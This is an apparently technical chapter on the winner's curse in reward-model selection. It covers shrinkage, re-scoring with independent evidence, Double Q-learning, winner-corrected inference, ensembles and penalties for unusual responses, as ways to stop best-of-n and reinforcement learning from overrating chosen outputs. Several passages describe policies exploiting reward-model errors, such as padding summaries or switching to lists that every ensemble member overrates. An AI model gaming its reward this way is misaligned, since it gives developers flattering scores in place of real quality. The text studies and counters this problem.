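To shrink a reward model's scores, a developer needs to know their error variance. Retraining on new comparisons measures only the part that comes from noise. In the earlier example, half of the error variance came from a lasting bias, so a developer who subtracts only the noise variance would estimate V as 1.5 instead of 1 and use a weight of 0.75. The winning score among 16 would then shrink to 1.87 on average, still well above the winner's average true value of 1.25.

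Fresh human judgments fix this because they measure true value directly. The developer asks judges to grade a sample of responses and fits a line that predicts the grade from the score. The slope of that line estimates the right weight, here 0.5, and includes the effect of lasting bias. The grades needn't be precise, since random errors make the slope less certain but don't bias it.

If the judges compare responses instead of grading them, the developer can fit

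P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × gap in score))

where a is the only number to estimate. An a of 0.5 means that a two-point gap predicts a win rate of 73% instead of 88%. This gives good predictions of win rates but shrinks the values slightly too much, because the true gap varies among pairs with the same score gap, which pulls win rates toward 50%.

The sample should include plenty of high-scoring responses. A random sample of 500 contains about five from the top 1% of scores, but nearly half the winners in best-of-64 come from that 1%. If the relation between score and true value changes at the top, five responses are too few to show it.

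As long as the fitted curve rises everywhere, recalibration won't change which response best-of-n picks. It can change the choice if the curve turns downward at high scores, or if the developer fits different curves for different kinds of response. Separate curves also directly correct the class bias described above. Suppose long and short responses are equally good on average, but the model scores the long ones two points higher. If both curves have a slope of 0.5, the curve for long responses will sit one point lower, so a long response needs to score two points higher to rank equal to a short one.

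### Bayesian reward models and weight penalties

Another approach builds the uncertainty into the reward model. A Bayesian reward model keeps a probability distribution over parameter settings, rather than the single setting that an ordinary reward model learns in training. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) approximates such a distribution from Bradley-Terry comparisons and uses its width to measure how many different reward functions would fit the same data.

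A response's score can be certain even when the reward model's parameters are very uncertain. Suppose that in the training comparisons polite answers always cite sources and rude ones never do. A weight of 3 on politeness and 0 on sources then fits as well as 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5. A polite answer with sources scores 3 under all these settings, but a polite answer without sources could score anything from 0 to 3. The developer therefore has to score each response under each plausible setting and compare the responses' average scores.

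The Laplace approximation estimates the distribution with little computation. The developer trains the model as usual and then measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The steeper the rise, the more precisely the comparisons determine the parameters. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that applied this method to a small set of added parameters and used the resulting uncertainty to reduce overoptimization in best-of-n. The paper's own model treats the reward as uncertain and updates it from a few demonstrations given at test time, so a developer could adapt it to a new kind of task without retraining.

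If the prior and noise model are right, the average score under this distribution is already the posterior mean, so shrinking it again would count the same uncertainty twice. Lowering uncertain scores below their posterior means is a different correction, a form of pessimism.

Penalizing large weights during training also amounts to a prior on the parameters. In the three-option example, this was the same as shrinking the scores, because each option's score was itself a parameter. The two corrections differ for the reward model whose only parameter is the number of points per extra word. After 100,000 comparisons, an ordinary weight penalty hardly changes that parameter, so the scores stay almost the same. But if extra length doesn't improve the responses to a particular prompt, the correct posterior mean is the same for all of them, and their scores should shrink all the way to the average.

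The penalty is also the same for every prompt, but reliability varies between prompts, so the right amount of value shrinkage does too. With an error variance of 1, the weight is 0.9 if the true values have a variance of 9, and 0.1 if their variance is 0.11.

### The dispute over priors

Ben-Haim accepts Smith and Winkler's proof but asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. His alternative, called info-gap analysis, needs no prior. The decision-maker names the lowest acceptable value and picks the option that would still reach it under the largest error, measured in units of that option's typical error:

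robustness = (score − lowest acceptable value) / typical error

For responses A and B in the ranking-reversal table, the typical errors are 1.73 and 0.5. B is more robust if the lowest acceptable value is 1.0 (1.0 against 0.58), but A is more robust if it is 1.4 (0.35 against 0.2). The method doesn't require a prior, but its answer depends on the lowest acceptable value, which may be just as hard to justify.

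A wrong prior can leave much of the curse uncorrected. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that people's priors will generally be too wide, because they reflect ignorance. Suppose V is really 1 but the developer assumes it is 4. The weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the average winner of 16 shrinks only from 2.50 to 2.0, so the overestimate falls from 1.25 to 0.75. Assuming a V of 0.25 instead causes an underestimate of 0.75.

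Effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, have argued about this for years. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell wrote in 2011 that donors shouldn't take explicit estimates of a charity's expected value literally, and should adjust them toward a prior. He doubted that a formal calculation could usually do this, and thought that people who tried one were adjusting far too little. Muehlhauser's essay that year recommended Smith and Winkler's calculation as the solution.

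Several readers of Muehlhauser's essay were unconvinced. One asked which prior to use for questions such as existential risk. Another objected that the assumptions in the example of equally good options guarantee that an analyst who follows formal estimates will beat an executive who relies on prior judgment, so the example can't show which of them would do better. A third suspected that correcting the estimates might only hide old mistakes, because the correction requires more guesses about the prior and the noise.

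The choice of prior matters most for speculative causes. If the errors in a well-studied charity's estimate are half as large as the spread of true values, the estimate gets a weight of 0.8. If a speculative charity's errors are twice that spread, its estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and, with a prior mean of zero, must be four times as high to tie. But if the true values of speculative charities are spread four times as widely, both weights are 0.8 and equal estimates tie. Supporters of speculative causes often believe the spread is that wide, and there are few completed projects to test this against.

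GiveWell doesn't apply an explicit correction for the optimizer's curse and relies partly on close scrutiny of its leading candidates. But it does discount some weak evidence. For example, it multiplies its estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13 because that estimate rests mostly on follow-ups to a single experiment. In the formula with a prior mean of zero, 0.13 is the right weight if the spread of the errors is about 2.6 times the spread of true effects. Shrinking the result again for the same uncertainty would be a mistake.

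Defenders of the correction reply that disagreement about the inputs doesn't refute the method. Refusing to choose a prior doesn't avoid the problem, because taking scores at face value is equivalent to assuming an infinitely wide prior. But the critics are right that including a prior isn't enough to remove the curse. The proof guarantees zero average disappointment only if true values are distributed according to the prior. A reward model's developer can check this much more easily than a charity evaluator can, by sampling thousands of responses and paying judges to grade some of them. The check is harder for rare kinds of prompt, where the scores are also likely to be noisiest.

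Some participants in the charity debate suggested testing how much a decision depends on the prior. In the ranking-reversal example, the choice depends on it very little. B stays ahead of A for any prior variance below 8 if the prior mean is 0, and for any prior mean below 1.27 if the prior variance is 1. Two developers could therefore disagree widely about the prior and still pick B. If their priors fell on opposite sides of one of those limits, they would do better to collect more judgments of A and B than to keep arguing about the prior.

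## Scoring the chosen output again on independent evidence

Shrinkage needs a prior, and people disagree about priors. A developer who can get more evidence can avoid this disagreement by using one set of evidence to choose an output and another to estimate its value. Statisticians call this sample splitting when both sets come from a single batch of data.

### Why the second score is right on average

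The re-scoring test described earlier works this way. One reward model picks a response, and another, trained on separate comparisons, scores it again. If the second model's error averages zero for every response and is independent of the first model's scores, that error also averages zero for the winner, so the new score doesn't overstate the winner's quality on average.

This argument needs no prior and places no conditions on the first model. Even if the first model were badly biased, the second score would be right on average for whichever output the first model picked.

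In the earlier example of 16 responses, with true values and errors that each have a variance of 1, the winner's first score averages 2.50. Its second score averages 1.25, which is its average true value. Shrinkage with the right prior gives the same average and is more precise for a single response, with a typical error of 0.71 compared with 1 for the second score. Re-scoring is better suited to averages, since over 500 prompts the average second score is typically off by 0.04.

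Averaging the two scores to use all the evidence brings back half of the overestimate. The second score also loses its independence as soon as it influences the choice, for example if the developer re-scores the top five responses and keeps the one with the highest new score.

The second score estimates the value of the chosen option, which may not be the best one. Berman and colleagues call disappointment the "selective" winner's curse. They distinguish it from the "global" winner's curse, which is the winning estimate minus the best option's true value. Disappointment always exceeds the global curse by the regret, which is the best option's true value minus the chosen option's. In Smith and Winkler's example with true values of −1, 0 and 1, expected regret is 0.32, so a correction that removes all the disappointment underestimates the best option's value by 0.32 on average.

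### What splitting costs

Re-scoring the chosen output doesn't change the choice, so regret stays the same. If the developer has to set aside some of the original evidence for re-scoring, leaving less evidence for the choice, regret goes up.

Suppose a reward model trained on all the available comparisons has an error variance of 1, all of it noise. Two models trained on half the comparisons each would have error variances of about 2. The best of 16 responses according to the full model is worth 1.25 on average, but the best according to a half-data model is worth only 1.02. Choosing with one half-data model and scoring with the other therefore gives an unbiased estimate of a worse response. The developer can instead choose outputs with the full model and use the half-data models only for measurement, but the measured value of 1.02 then understates what the full model's choices are worth.

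Berman and colleagues give a formula for the loss when there are two options. If their true values differ by d, and the estimated difference has a standard error of s, then

expected regret = d × Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Choosing with half the data multiplies s by 1.41. When d equals s, the chance of picking the worse option rises from 16% to 24%. When d is twice s, it rises from 2.3% to 7.9%.

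Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, measured the same loss in simulations of JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. On average, the site that looked best on half the data raised participants' earnings by $514 less than the site that looked best on all of it, a loss of more than 26% of the effect.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The analyst chooses an output with the first half of the evidence and estimates its value with the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. If the two halves lead to different choices, the average isn't an estimate of either output's value.

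### Double Q-learning

Reinforcement learning has used this kind of re-scoring since 2010, when Hado van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, applied it to a popular algorithm called Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state, meaning the total reward it can expect from then on. After taking action a in state s, receiving a reward and reaching state s′, the agent moves its estimate for a toward

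reward + γ × the highest estimated value in s′

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The highest of several imperfect estimates is too high on average, so the new target is too high as well. The agent then uses the inflated estimate in its targets for earlier states, and the error spreads.

Double Q-learning keeps two tables, A and B:

1. The agent takes an action, receives a reward and reaches s′. It can use both tables to pick the action.
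2. It chooses one table to update at random, say A.
3. It finds the action in s′ with the highest value in table A.
4. It looks up the value of that action in table B.
5. It moves A's estimate toward the reward plus γ times B's value.

When the agent updates table B, the two tables swap roles. Each experience changes only one table, so the errors in A that made an action look best don't raise its value in B.

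Van Hasselt tested both algorithms on roulette, with 170 possible $1 bets and the option of walking away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning estimated the value of every bet at more than $22 with one common learning-rate schedule and about $9.60 with a better one. The estimates are this high because the errors accumulate. With the experiment's γ of 0.95, an overestimate of $1 at every step adds up to $20. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

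He also proved that the two-table estimate is never higher, on average, than the value of the best action, and is lower whenever the agent might pick a worse one. In the example above, it is lower by 0.32.

In a second test, an agent had to cross a small grid. Double Q-learning earned much higher rewards than Q-learning, even though its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly more accurate. Re-scoring can improve choices here because the new scores become the training targets for later choices. When a developer re-scores the winner of best-of-n once, no later choice depends on the new score.

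The errors in the two tables need to be independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, extended the method to neural networks, using a delayed copy of the network in place of the second table. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that the copy's errors remain correlated with the original's, so some overestimation persists. They instead trained two value functions on different batches of experience, which reduced overestimation further and outperformed the delayed copy on 47 of 57 Atari games.

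For best-of-n with normal errors of equal size, the second score still contains half of the overestimate if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 90% of it if the correlation is 0.9.

### Correcting the winner without new data

Andrews and colleagues wanted to correct the estimate for a winning option without giving up any data. In JOBSTART, 12 of the 13 sites had small effects, but the program in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The Department of Labor then tried to reproduce that program at 12 other sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This raised the question of whether luck explained San Jose's large effect.

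The method relies on the fact that a winning estimate must be higher than the runner-up's. If the errors are independent and normal, and the trial is repeated with the same rival scores, San Jose's estimates in the repeats it wins follow a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score. For any assumed true value, the analyst can calculate the probability that a winning estimate would be at least as high as the one San Jose got. The corrected estimate is the true value that makes this probability 50%, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

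The correction depends heavily on the runner-up. Suppose the winner's estimate is 2.0 and errors have a standard deviation of 1:

| Runner-up's estimate | Winner's corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 |
| 1.9 | −4.8 |

When the runner-up is far behind, the winner would probably have won anyway, so its estimate needs almost no correction. A near-tie is what we would expect if the winner's true value were low, but we can't infer much from it about how low.

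San Jose was far ahead of the other sites, and the correction changed its estimate by no more than $3. Luck in the original trial therefore can't explain why the later programs failed, although the calculation relies on standard errors that Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct from published significance levels.

The method also gives confidence intervals that are valid conditional on the winner. Among repeats in which a particular option wins, a 95% interval contains that option's true value 95% of the time. When Andrews and colleagues estimated how much children gain from moving to the neighborhoods with the best-looking economic prospects, these conditional intervals had an average width of 21.46 percentile points of adult income, compared with 1.13 for ordinary intervals. In most cases they recommend a hybrid method, whose intervals had an average width of 3.58 but which guarantees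 95% coverage only on average over all possible winners.

In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) also aim only for coverage on average. The simplest way to get it is to make the intervals wide enough that all of them, including the winner's, probably contain their true values at once. With 16 options, each interval must extend about 3.0 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. Their "zoom correction" narrows the winner's interval when few other options are close to the winner. If the winner is far enough ahead, its interval shrinks to the ordinary 1.96 standard errors. The method works even when the options' errors are correlated in unknown ways.

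Conditional intervals work poorly for best-of-n because the top scores are usually close together. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that existing conditional intervals can be infinitely long when scores are close. In the example with 16 responses, the winner leads the runner-up by 0.68 on average. With that lead, the 95% conditional interval runs from 5.6 points below the winning score to 1.9 points above it.

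All these methods also assume that each estimate is unbiased before selection. This assumption is reasonable for average earnings in a randomized trial, but it fails for a reward model that consistently scores long responses too high.

### When correction is worth the cost

Removing the average overestimate can make an individual estimate less accurate. Suppose two options are equally good, and each option's estimate has an error variance of 1 when it uses all the data. The higher estimate has a mean squared error of 1, even though it is 0.56 too high on average. Choosing with half the data and estimating with the other half removes the overestimate but doubles the mean squared error to 2. With 16 equally good options, the overestimate is much larger, and splitting the data reduces the mean squared error from 3.4 to 2.

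In the simulated A/B tests described earlier, Berman and colleagues also compared how well each method removes the average overestimate. To remove it, they recommend cross-fitting when the two versions differ by at most half a standard deviation of individual outcomes. At 0.8 standard deviations, they recommend no correction because the better version nearly always wins.

Correcting an estimate can make it harder to test a new version against an established one. The correction makes the estimate more variable, so a company may no longer be able to tell whether the new version is better, and may reject a real improvement.

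The extra variability matters less to a developer who reports the average winning score over many prompts, because most of it cancels out.

### When a second model repeats the error

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that separate data may not be enough when a fitted model supplies the second estimate. In this approach, which they call model-based evaluation, an analyst fits a model that predicts the outcome of each decision, chooses the decisions with the best predictions, and then reports what a model predicts for them.

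Their survey of *Management Science* articles from 2015 to 2024 shows how common this is. A search found 875 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 111 from their titles and abstracts. The researchers read those in full and kept 55. Of the 53 that used model-based evaluation, 35 used exactly the same model for both steps. Twenty-five defended their results by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by citing its stability across samples. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data.

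Even those four aren't safe. When the evaluation model comes from independent data,

expected reported value = true value + average bias of the evaluation model on the chosen decisions

A model's errors can average zero over ordinary decisions without averaging zero over the chosen ones. Bastani and colleagues give two examples.

Suppose a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose, from 0 at no dose to 1 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops steadily to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited, noiseless data on random doses and fits a straight line through zero. The line has a slope of 0.995 and explains 96% of the variation in benefit. Going by the line, the best dose is 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the true benefit is 0. A second analyst who fits a line to new data will get the same line, which will appear to confirm the prediction.

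Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They argue that real problems have many more variables, and so more places where a simple model can be wrong without losing much overall accuracy.

**A penalty on large weights.** The other example has a model that can represent the truth exactly. Refugees go to one of two cities, A or B, and each has one characteristic, x, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The true outcome is x plus noise in either city, so it makes no difference where anyone goes. The model predicts

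- in city A: c₁ × x
- in city B: (c₁ + c₂) × x

The correct values are c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0. But nearly all the past refugees went to B, so the data determine the sum of the two weights and provide almost no information about how to divide it.

Ridge regression chooses the weights arbitrarily, by penalizing the sum of their squares. The penalty is 1 for weights of 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, but only 0.5 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The model therefore predicts x in city B, which is right, and 0.5x in city A, which is wrong. For someone with x = −1, it predicts −1 in B and −0.5 in A, so it assigns everyone with a negative x to A. It predicts an average gain of 0.20 if x follows a standard normal distribution, but the true gain is zero.

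A model trained on new data will divide the weights in the same way and predict the same gain. Without the penalty, the few refugees in A would determine the division, which would vary widely between datasets. Each model would then be less accurate about A, but a second model would reveal the first one's error because its own would be different. The penalty that prevents overfitting replaces this noise with systematic error, which re-scoring can't detect.

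The proof assumes that city A receives a smaller share of refugees as the dataset grows. If that share stayed fixed, the overestimate would eventually disappear.

### The refugee-matching dispute

Bastani and colleagues then tested model-based evaluation on a realistic problem, in which resettlement agencies decide where arriving refugees will live. In 2018, Bansak and colleagues proposed using a model to predict each refugee's chance of employment in each location and assigning people accordingly. Published estimates of the resulting gain in employment range from 22% to 75%.

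The simulation copied the reported characteristics of the refugees and the sizes of 43 locations. A refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal effect and a location effect, so no one was especially suited to any place. As long as every location was filled to capacity, every assignment gave the same expected number of people employed.

The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. With the 2018 method, the reported gains were around 60%, although the true gain was zero. The reported gains were smaller with two other types of model. The researchers then re-scored the assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the training data. This removed little or none of the error for one type of model, some of it for another, and most of it for the third. The third type still made large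 errors in other versions of the simulation.

For a trustworthy estimate, they recommend **inverse probability weighting** (IPW), which does without a model of outcomes. It works when past assignments were random with known probabilities. The analyst keeps only the people who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and counts each one in inverse proportion to the probability of that assignment:

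estimated number employed = sum over matching people of (1 if employed, 0 if not) / (probability of their past assignment)

Someone who had a 2% chance of going to the matching location counts as 50 people. On average, this weighting makes up for the people whose past assignment didn't match.

IPW's weakness is that few people match. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match, and an employment rate calculated from 23 people is typically off by about 10 percentage points. In the simulation, IPW was right on average but too variable to be useful. Bastani and colleagues consider medium-sized datasets the most dangerous because they are large enough to produce models that look accurate and stable, but too small for a model-free check to reveal the models' errors.

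The simulation shows that the evaluation method can estimate large gains when there are none. The researchers stress that it doesn't show that the real assignment policies fail. They sent their criticism to the developers of those policies before publishing it, and one group responded with new estimates.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-evaluated the policy with real records from a large American resettlement agency, where past assignments had been close to random. They used IPW and augmented IPW, a variant that starts from the model's predictions for everyone and corrects them with the weighted prediction errors for people whose actual assignment matches the policy's. If the assignment probabilities are right, the augmented IPW estimate is right on average even when the model is wrong.

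The table gives some of their estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Employment was about 34% without the policy. "Grouped" means the analysts treated all the smallest locations as one, to avoid extreme weights.

| Data and models | Model-based | IPW | Augmented IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original, grouped | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
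| New | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| New, grouped | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce their original results. In their ten analyses, the IPW estimate was higher than the model-based one six times and lower four times, so the model-based estimates show no sign of consistent exaggeration. But the ten analyses reuse the same two sets of records, and in four of them the IPW interval includes zero. The evidence favors a real gain but is too imprecise to rule out that the model-based figures are several points too high.

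Bansak and colleagues suggest that the method did so well on real data, despite having produced large false gains in a simulation, because their models were cautious. A penalty in such models pulls predictions toward the average, so if some refugees really are better suited to some places, the models will underestimate the benefit of matching them. In the simulation, matching had no benefit, and any pattern the models found was false. The same kind of penalty can therefore cause either an overestimate or an underestimate, depending on whether the options really differ in the way the model predicts.

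### Re-scoring with a second reward model

When a reward model chooses a response, reporting that model's score as the response's value is model-based evaluation. Scoring the response again with a second reward model trained on new comparisons removes the part of the overestimate due to noise, but the second model may share the first model's other errors.

The ridge example has a counterpart in reward models. In the earlier example where polite answers always cited sources and rude ones never did, the comparisons determined only the combined weight of politeness and sources, which was 3. With a penalty on large weights, every model assigns a weight of 1.5 to each. Suppose people care only about sources. Given one polite and one rude answer, neither with sources, the reward model picks the polite one and scores it 1.5. Its true value is 0, but a second model trained on new comparisons of the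 same kind will also score it 1.5.

Agreement between two such models is therefore weak evidence that a score is right. The second model is more informative if it differs in ways that might change its systematic errors. For example, a developer could start from a different pretrained language model, or collect new comparisons in which politeness and sources don't go together. The new comparisons are more reliable because they show which of the two features people care about.

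### Re-scoring with fresh human judgment

Reward model developers can always show the chosen response to a new judge, so they usually don't need to reconstruct its value from past data. Resettlement agencies don't have this option, because nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in a city they never went to. Judges only have to see the winning responses and something to compare them with, so a few hundred judgments may be enough to estimate how much the reward model overrates the winners on average.

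If new judgments are impossible, IPW can make use of old ones. Suppose judges have already graded 1,000 ordinary responses, each to a different prompt, and the reward model never trained on those grades. To estimate how good the best of n would be, the developer gives each response a weight of

n × u^(n−1)

where u is its percentile among the reward model's scores for that prompt. This is the density from the best-of-n formula for KL divergence. With n = 16, a response at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 13.8, and one at the median gets less than 0.001. Because most grades hardly count, the 1,000 old grades are worth only about as much as 120 equally weighted ones, and with n = 64 only about 30.

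Fresh judges don't share the errors that reward models make for technical reasons, such as an arbitrary division of weights. But they may be fooled in the same ways as the judges who labeled the training data, as in the robot-hand example.

Suppose the reward model's total error variance is again 1, made up of 0.4 from noise, 0.4 from systematic error that only the models share, and 0.2 from mistakes that human judges make as well. If these errors are independent and normal, each contributes to the overestimate in proportion to its variance. For the best of 16 responses, the average results are:

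| Source of the winner's score | Average score | Remaining overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| A second model of the same kind | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Fresh human judges | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| True value | 1.25 | 0 |

More judges of the same kind would make the 1.50 estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1.25. To remove the last 0.25, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the judges' impressions. For example, the developer could run a computer program on test cases, or have judges check a factual answer's claims against reliable sources before they grade it.

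## Penalizing uncertain scores and selecting less hard

Scoring the chosen output again shows how good it is, but only after the choice has been made. To make better choices, a developer has to change the selection itself, either by lowering the scores that look least reliable or by selecting less aggressively.

### Choosing by a cautious estimate

Pessimism means choosing by a low but plausible value for each option instead of the best single estimate. The usual form is

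cautious score = score − k × typical error

where the developer sets k. In the ranking-reversal example, response A scored 2.0 with a typical error of 1.73, and response B scored 1.5 with a typical error of 0.5. With k = 1, A falls to 0.27 and B to 1.0, so B wins, as it did under shrinkage.

Shrinkage is meant to give an estimate that is right on average, and pessimism a value that the option will probably exceed. Shrinkage also subtracts more from a score the further it lies above the prior mean, while pessimism subtracts the same amount from every score with the same typical error. To beat B, A would need a score above 4.8 under shrinkage, but only 2.7 under pessimism with k = 1. If A had scored 4, pessimism with k = 1 would have picked it, although B would still have been better on average. With k = 3, A would need 5.2, so pessimism would reject A at a score of 5, although A would be slightly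 better on average.

If every score is equally noisy, pessimism lowers the reported score but leaves the ranking and the regret unchanged. In the running example, where true values and errors both have a variance of 1, the winner of 16 responses is overrated by 1.25 on average. Subtracting one standard deviation of the error leaves an overestimate of 0.25, and subtracting two gives an underestimate of 0.75. With four responses, subtracting one already gives an underestimate, so no single k corrects the score exactly for every n.

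Pessimism reduces regret when some scores are much noisier than others and the developer knows which. In the earlier example, 1% of the 1,000 responses had errors with a standard deviation of 10. With k = 1, one of those noisily scored responses is still selected about 63% of the time. With k = 2, this drops to about 10%, and the selected response is usually the best of the accurately scored ones.

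Penalizing uncertain scores can make selection worse when the reward model is good. Suppose the scores are perfect, but the developer's estimates of uncertainty vary between responses for reasons unrelated to quality. The penalties then act as noise. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5, the response selected from 16 has an average quality of 1.58 instead of 1.77.

### Ensembles

To use pessimism, a developer needs an estimate of the typical error for each response. One way to get it is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see how much their scores disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining the scores: taking their mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean. Here is how the three rules treat some made-up scores from five models:

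| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Q | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| R | 1.5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The mean ranks P above Q because of one very high score, while both cautious rules rank Q above P. The lowest-score rule also ranks Q above R, even though four of the five models score R far higher. The variance penalty correctly ranks R above Q, but it depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the penalty.

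The lowest-score rule also requires all the models to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure. If one model scored every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others did, the lowest score would always come from that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

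Ranking responses by their lowest score across several reward models can work less well than ranking them by their mean score. Suppose five models trained on separate comparisons score the 16 responses of the running example, and their errors are independent. Ranking by a single model's score selects a response worth 1.25. Ranking by the mean selects one worth 1.61, with a score of 1.93. Ranking by the lowest score selects one worth about 1.5, with a score of about 1.0. That choice is slightly worse than the one selected by the mean, though it is better than its score suggests instead of worse. Ranking by the lowest score is the better method only when a few scores are badly wrong, as with response P.

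The experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller reward models trained on its labels. In half the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds.

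The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a typical single model when labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but using the ensemble's mean score did when labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty (strength 0.01) stopped it completely. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty 20 times as strong, and the resulting policy was much worse. Under noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained against their mean, but only by about 20% when the variance was penalized. This suggests that the policy trained against the mean had found outputs that some members overrated.

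These results are encouraging, but the setting favors ensembles. A gold reward model made all the labels, so nobody tested whether the ensembles would catch errors that every member learns from human comparisons. Members trained on the same data also share its noise, so their disagreement understates that noise. Training each of five members on a different fifth of the data wouldn't help much, because their average would be as noisy as one model trained on all of it.

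### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed within each size, and then turned each one into a reward model five times. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles built from several.

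All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time. When a model scored a response highest, models with the same pretraining also overrated it, while models with different pretraining scored it significantly lower.

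Ensembles with varied pretraining did better than ensembles that shared pretraining. On a summarization task, with best-of-n and the largest reward models, a still larger reward model scored the summaries they selected above the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Taking the mean was usually the best way to combine scores, or close to it.

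Even the more varied ensembles failed when all members had the same bias. About 8% of the answers in one dataset were lists, and people had preferred them no more often than rejected them. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. On another task, summaries doubled in length. On a third, where the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. In each case, all the members scored the change as an improvement, so a penalty on disagreement could not discourage it. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble measures uncertainty well near its training data, but its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from it.

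In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) have since proved a result that covers both outcomes. It applies to a policy optimized against the mean score of an ensemble whose members come from independent training runs of the same kind. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true value approaches what it would be if optimized against the average score of all possible members, and the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of members. If that average is correct, the ensemble approaches perfect performance, but if it is biased, adding members only reproduces the bias more precisely.

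In the running example, suppose the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. A single model overrates the winner of 16 by 1.25. The mean of five models overrates it by 0.84, and adding more models can't bring this below 0.72. The winner's true value rises from 1.25 with one model to 1.40 with five and 1.44 with unlimited models. Averaging reduces both disappointment and regret, up to a limit set by the error the models share. If the reward model is already good, the only downside of averaging is the extra computation.

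### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Another approach is to penalize responses that look unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network's error is larger on responses unlike those it was trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the score.

They tested this on problems with checkable answers, using n up to 512. They trained the small network only on responses to grade-school math problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

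| Problems | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| Other reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On the first set, the combination was best and lost little accuracy at large n. On the other two, the developer would have done better to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar response, because the high scores had become misleading and a moderate penalty couldn't outweigh them.

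In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a word problem first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty also moved a short, correct solution to another problem from 976th to first. An ensemble might have missed this error, since every member could have learned to give long solutions high scores.

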